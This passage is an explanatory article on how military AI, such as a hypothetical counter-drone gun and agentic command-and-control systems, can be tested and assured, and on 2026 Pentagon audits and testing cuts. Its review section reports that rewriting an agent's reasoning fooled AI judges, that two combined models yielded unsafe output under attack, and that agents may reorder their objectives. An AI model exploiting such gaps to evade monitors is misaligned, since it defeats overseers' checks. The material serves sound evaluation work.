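The last row gives the limit for the whole gun, including the transponder lockout and the operator. No number of trials can demonstrate a limit of zero, so an authority that sets the limit at "never" has to rely on the design. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than tightening the limit. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence raises the number of trials from 2,995 to 4,603.

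The 95 per cent describes the test, though people often misread it as the chance that the gun meets its limit. If manufacturers submitted 100 guns that each failed on average once in 1,000 passes, about five would get through 2,995 passes without failing, by luck. The chance that a particular gun meets its limit also depends on how many bad guns manufacturers submit.

The test can also reject a gun that meets the requirement. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 passes, a gun that fails once in 3,000 has a third of the allowed failure rate, but only a 37 per cent chance of completing 2,995 passes without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000.

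The testers can allow one failure and still support the same limit, but they then need about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 with no failures. They have to choose between these two rules before testing starts. If they plan for 2,995 trials and extend the test only when they see a failure, a gun exactly at the limit passes nearly 8 per cent of the time instead of 5.

The gun's software must meet the limit in each combination of conditions, so it needs more testing than a single row of the table shows. Three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, and drones present or absent make 18 combinations. Testing them all, without varying the aircraft or the distance, would take 18 × 89,871, or about 1.6 million, failure-free passes, which only a simulator could supply.

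### How real tests break the assumptions

The formula assumes that every pass is independent. Suppose testers fly 50 passes a day for 60 days. Each day's passes share the same weather, helicopter and perhaps pilot, so if one goes well the others probably will too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 passes are equivalent to 3,000 ÷ 5.9, or about 508 independent ones, and support a limit of only 1 in 170. Replaying a stored picture to a frozen classifier is worse, since a thousand replays count as one trial.

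The trials must also resemble the passes the gun will encounter in service. Boundary testing deliberately departs from this, so the three wrong labels in six runs of the bisection search for the fog boundary don't show that the classifier is wrong half the time. The runs also weren't independent, since each result determined where the next run went. Importance sampling can convert deliberately chosen runs into a failure rate, but only if testers know how common the conditions are. The gun's testers therefore need one set of runs to find failures and another, drawn at random from the expected conditions, to estimate the failure rate.

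Finally, the system has to stay the same. If developers retrain the classifier every month, testers can observe each version on only about 1,200 passes at the airfield. Even with no failures, 1,200 passes support a limit of only 1 in 400. Testers can replay recorded passes to each new version, which takes hours instead of years, but they have to hide the recordings from the developers and keep adding new ones.

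### Proving that an output cannot occur

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For a neural network, the simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value that each internal number can take anywhere in a region of inputs. Imagine a tiny network with two inputs, a between 0.2 and 0.4 and b between 0.5 and 0.9. It calculates:

- h = 2a − b, or 0 if that is negative
- k = a + b − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative
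- drone score = h − k

The network labels an object "drone" if the score is above 0. In this region h is at most 0.3 and k is at least 0.2, so the score can't exceed 0.1. That bound doesn't rule out the label "drone", but it is too pessimistic, because h is highest when a is 0.4 and k is lowest when a is 0.2, and a can't have both values at once.

Engineers can reduce this pessimism by splitting the region. When a is between 0.2 and 0.3, h is at most 0.1 and k at least 0.2, so the score can't exceed −0.1. When a is between 0.3 and 0.4, h is at most 0.3 and k at least 0.3, so the score can't exceed 0. The network therefore never outputs "drone" for any of the infinitely many inputs in the region. A real image classifier has far more numbers to bound and may need too many splits to be practical, so engineers usually have to settle for small regions or small networks.

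The proof also covers only the region that engineers specify. For the gun, they could specify every picture that differs from one stored photograph of a helicopter by at most two shades in each pixel. A picture of the same helicopter turned by ten degrees would fall outside that region. They couldn't specify every picture of a helicopter, because if they could write that definition, they wouldn't need a trained classifier.

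Proof suits the gun's hand-written software better. Engineers could prove that the program never issues a fire command after it receives a cease command, whatever the classifier outputs. They would still need to test the relay that carries out the command, and to check that the specification defines what happens if the computer restarts between the two commands.

The same difficulty limits proofs about AI that plans operations. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property a proof needs. They suggest proving that the system stays within limits on what it may do, such as needing prior authorisation for certain actions, instead of proving that its plans are good.

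### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. It lets an official combine trials, proofs and inspections, none of which is sufficient alone. Richard and colleagues consider the argument as necessary as the claims and the evidence, because without it a programme can have many test results that aren't relevant to how the system behaves in the field.

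Part of the gun's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument that the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The lockout fails to block a shot in at most 1 pass in 1,000 | 2,995 passes without a failure | The test aircraft had transponders as old and worn as those at the airfield |
| The software wrongly decides to fire in at most 1 pass in 30,000 | 1.6 million simulated passes and 24 live ones | Labels switched at about the same visibility in simulated and real fog |
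| The operator fails to stop at most 1 wrong shot in 10 | 40 hidden wrong shots, of which 4 got through | The operators were as tired and busy as they would be at the airfield |
| The three layers fail independently | None | Damaged helicopters may defeat all three |

Setting out the case like this shows that the last claim has no support and that the operator trial is too small to rule out a true miss rate as high as 24 per cent among the operators. At that rate, the gun as a whole would fire at a crewed aircraft once in 125 million passes, more than twice as often as the army allows.

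A programme office that writes its own case has an incentive to look for supporting evidence. Someone outside the office, preferably a tester, should have the job of looking for flaws in each argument before the official reads it.

### Staged fielding and evidence that expires

Some evidence is much easier to collect in service. An army could install thirty guns at thirty airfields with their firing circuits disconnected, and record every command to fire. With 40 aircraft passes per gun per day, the trial would cover 1,200 passes a day. It would take about 75 days to reach the 89,871 passes needed for a limit of 1 in 30,000. The aircraft and weather would be real, and a wrong command would hurt nobody. But 75 summer days would include no snow, and the result would be an average over the conditions that happened to occur.

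The army could then connect the guns during hours when no crewed aircraft fly, and later allow normal use in the conditions that the records cover. Each stage would need a rule, written beforehand, for when to move to the next stage or return to an earlier one.

Monitoring also reveals when a system gets worse, but slowly if only one gun is monitored. If the software's error rate rose tenfold, from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,000, thirty guns would produce a wrong command every 2.5 days on average instead of every 25. A single gun would take 75 days on average to produce its first. The monitor also needs a fixed baseline. Richard and colleagues warn that if the baseline for normal behaviour keeps updating, a slow decline can become part of it without raising an alarm.

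Because systems and their surroundings change, the evidence should have an expiry date and an owner who must renew it. For the gun, it might expire after a year, after any retraining, or when a new type of helicopter arrives. Retesting everything after every change would leave the gun switched off for much of the year, so Richard and colleagues look to other industries for ways to limit retesting. American medical regulators can approve a plan in advance that lets a manufacturer make a defined range of changes. Aviation and nuclear power offer models for reopening an approval when a system's behaviour changes.

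They also describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it and the fielded system the same inputs. If the outputs diverge, something in the fielded version has changed. The comparison would reveal little about the gun's classifier, whose parameters stay fixed between updates, but it is more useful for AI that retains information from earlier use.

### The August 2026 review of testing practices

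An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and often using software tools and stored memories. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously. Two months later Richard and colleagues published a review of how far existing methods could rigorously test such agents in command and control, the work of directing military forces.

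They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. The review leaves out conventional machine learning, such as the gun's classifier. It identifies eight assumptions and argues that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption | How an agent can weaken it |
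|---|---|
| Testers can specify the relevant behaviour and divide it into groups | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
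| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, perhaps because it misread the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Three agents write sound plans that assume different troop positions |
| An operator can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than staff can check them |

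The trial-count formula is valid only if trials are repeatable and the evidence stays current. If an agent's memory changes every day, 2,995 trials spread over 75 days test 75 slightly different systems. Testers can restore the same starting memory before every run, but the result then applies only to the agent with that starting memory.

Richard and colleagues next ask what testers would have to show to recover the first seven assumptions. They arrive at ten claims:

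| Claim | What testers would have to show | Available methods and their limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission envelope | The agent is trustworthy in one defined role and context | Sampling from a declared set of conditions, as car testers do, though battle is harder to describe |
| Correct trajectories | They can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks good | Checks on each step, which take a lot of labelling |
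| Executable constraints | Rules check dangerous actions before the agent commits to them | Software that blocks forbidden actions, if someone can state the rule precisely |
| Discrimination | They can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation | Repeated runs from a fixed start, though averages can hide local instability |
| Diagnosis | They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and altered memories, though logs alone don't show the cause |
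| Correction | A correction reaches everything that depends on the error in time | Tracing and rollback, though damage can build up first |
| Composition | Confidence in single agents also holds for the team | Tests and mock attacks on the whole team, with no standard protocol |
| Interfaces | They can observe and describe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages and structured handovers |
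| Attribution and propagation | They can trace a failure to its origin and follow its spread | Planted faults and independent checks between agents, the latter still a proposal |
| Emergence | They can detect new abilities or goals in the team | Measures of drift, with thresholds that nobody has validated |

The documents don't support a broad claim such as "this planning system is safe to use". Four narrower claims could be supported if the methods mature: that an agent works within a bounded mission, that its steps and its final answer are both correct, that enforceable rules block certain actions, and that testers have measured how much the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

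For a planning agent, a claim of this kind might cover one planning problem and one starting memory. If the agent completed 299 independent runs without proposing to move a unit outside its authority, the testers could claim that the rate of such proposals is below 1 in 100 for that problem and memory. The claim is narrow, but a commander could use it, particularly if separate software also blocked unauthorised orders.

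Checking every step by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use another AI model to judge the record. In one experiment the review cites, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who can influence what an agent writes might therefore influence how it is judged. Richard and colleagues recommend such judges for exploration and for sorting cases, but consider them less suitable for certification.

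Testing agents one at a time can also give misleading results. In one experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and no military system, but it gives good reason to test the whole team of agents together.

The review describes the problem carefully but gives weaker evidence of its size. Its researchers ran no trials and inferred the strain on each assumption from how agents and tests work. They saw only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They also chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the proposed remedies come from recent papers, and nobody has tried them in military command and control.

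It also does not test the eighth assumption, that an operator can supervise the system. Testing this would require trials with people and a stable baseline for judging how much they should rely on the machine. Governments usually promise both rigorous testing and human oversight, so the review leaves the promise of oversight largely unexamined.

### The October 2026 audit

*Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, the audit office of Congress, examines whether the Pentagon is carrying out its policies on "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon adopted the approach partly to speed up the use of AI, on the theory that troops will accept systems they trust. In 2022 it set out 64 lines of effort to put the approach into practice.

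The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads this work, while the armed services and agencies carry out much of it. Officials there told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of its coordinating forum and address its shortage of Responsible AI staff, and that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier advice on similar problems.

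According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog account of the audit, the forum didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

The auditors also surveyed ten military organisations about one AI project each, including one on automatic target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

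These answers are hard to interpret, because a team that has identified risks may simply have looked harder than one that hasn't, and some projects were at an early stage. NPR quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, as saying that the tenets come from a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction. Ten projects can't represent 378, and the survey doesn't show whether any weapon had passed adequate tests. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because staged fielding works only if someone watches the system in service.

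According to one Air Force response reported in Bot Mutiny, companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on can't be sure that their test examples are new to it.

The Pentagon accepted both recommendations made to it, but NPR reports that it hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

### The operational testing office after the cuts

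On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the results. The office had regained some posts by January 2026, bringing its total to 45. The team for land warfare, which would probably oversee an army's counter-drone gun, fell from 19 posts to 4, then rose to 5. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. On these figures, the office went from about two programmes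 per civilian post to nearly four. This ratio is crude because it counts administrative posts and excludes military ones.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staff also pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. Those gaps matter for the gun because an enemy may jam its radar or send false signals.

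Staff also feared that the services would use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Military Times reports that about 110 active projects were using this route in February 2026 and that the office was overseeing 15 of them.

The shorter list doesn't show that 92 weapons lost necessary scrutiny. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee others. The services' own test agencies still run trials.

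### The dispute over speed

In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth said the risks of delay in military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In November 2025 he had said of the wider policy, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The Pentagon would accept a greater chance of disappointing purchases so that troops spend less time without equipment they need.

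Officials also argued that the cuts would save money. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes Hegseth's estimate of more than $300 million a year and the department's aim of removing "redundancy in the defense acquisition system". The complaint about slowness, at least, has independent support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, found that the Pentagon still struggled to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

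Critics reply that the department has weakened the people who could make it safe to field systems quickly. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the 2025 reorganisation "reckless and damaging" and warned that it would expose troops and taxpayers to untested systems.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, take a position between the two. They think that many barriers to AI were overdue for removal, but that the department hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. Its January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and called for adopting the most advanced AI models within 30 days of release. The White House memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four aims, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it named no office to provide assurance and directed no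 money to it. They add that troops may come to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has identified how it fails.

Thirty days may be enough for automated tests, since a computer can put millions of questions to a model in that time. It is little time to recruit officers, put them under realistic pressure and find out whether they notice bad advice. The next model might arrive before such a trial ended.

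Hegseth's distinction between acquisition risk and operational risk works when a fault only wastes money. If the army buys a gun that can't hit drones, it loses the money and can buy another. But if the gun tends to fire at helicopters in snow and nobody has discovered this, fielding it early shifts the danger from the programme to the crews and raises the operational risk.

Fielding early can still be right. Suppose the evidence so far shows only that the gun fires at a crewed aircraft in fewer than 1 pass in 100,000. At 40 passes a day, that means at most one wrong shot in nearly seven years, or about 1.5 deaths a year if each shot killed all ten people aboard. An airfield that loses twelve soldiers a year to drones the gun would stop should probably switch it on, and keep its helicopters away while it is active. An airfield that nobody attacks would gain almost nothing by taking the same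 risk, so the same evidence is not enough to field the gun there.

This reasoning supports fielding a system before its trials are complete, provided testers continue to collect evidence afterwards. It doesn't justify cutting the staff who would do that work. Speed and testing also conflict less than either side's rhetoric suggests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the Pentagon considers modernised testing crucial to faster delivery. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies didn't fully reflect four practices of successful product developers. The news report *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) lists these as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital models of the product, and repeatedly asking users for feedback. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation to bring testers into early planning, and GAO recorded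 in March 2026 that the department planned to revise its policies.

The capacity of the central US weapons testing office has clearly fallen, though "dismantled" is probably too strong a word, since the office survives and has regained some staff. Military Times points out that the auditors identified a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer specialists will also document fewer faults. Congress ordered the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but had not received the report by May 2026.
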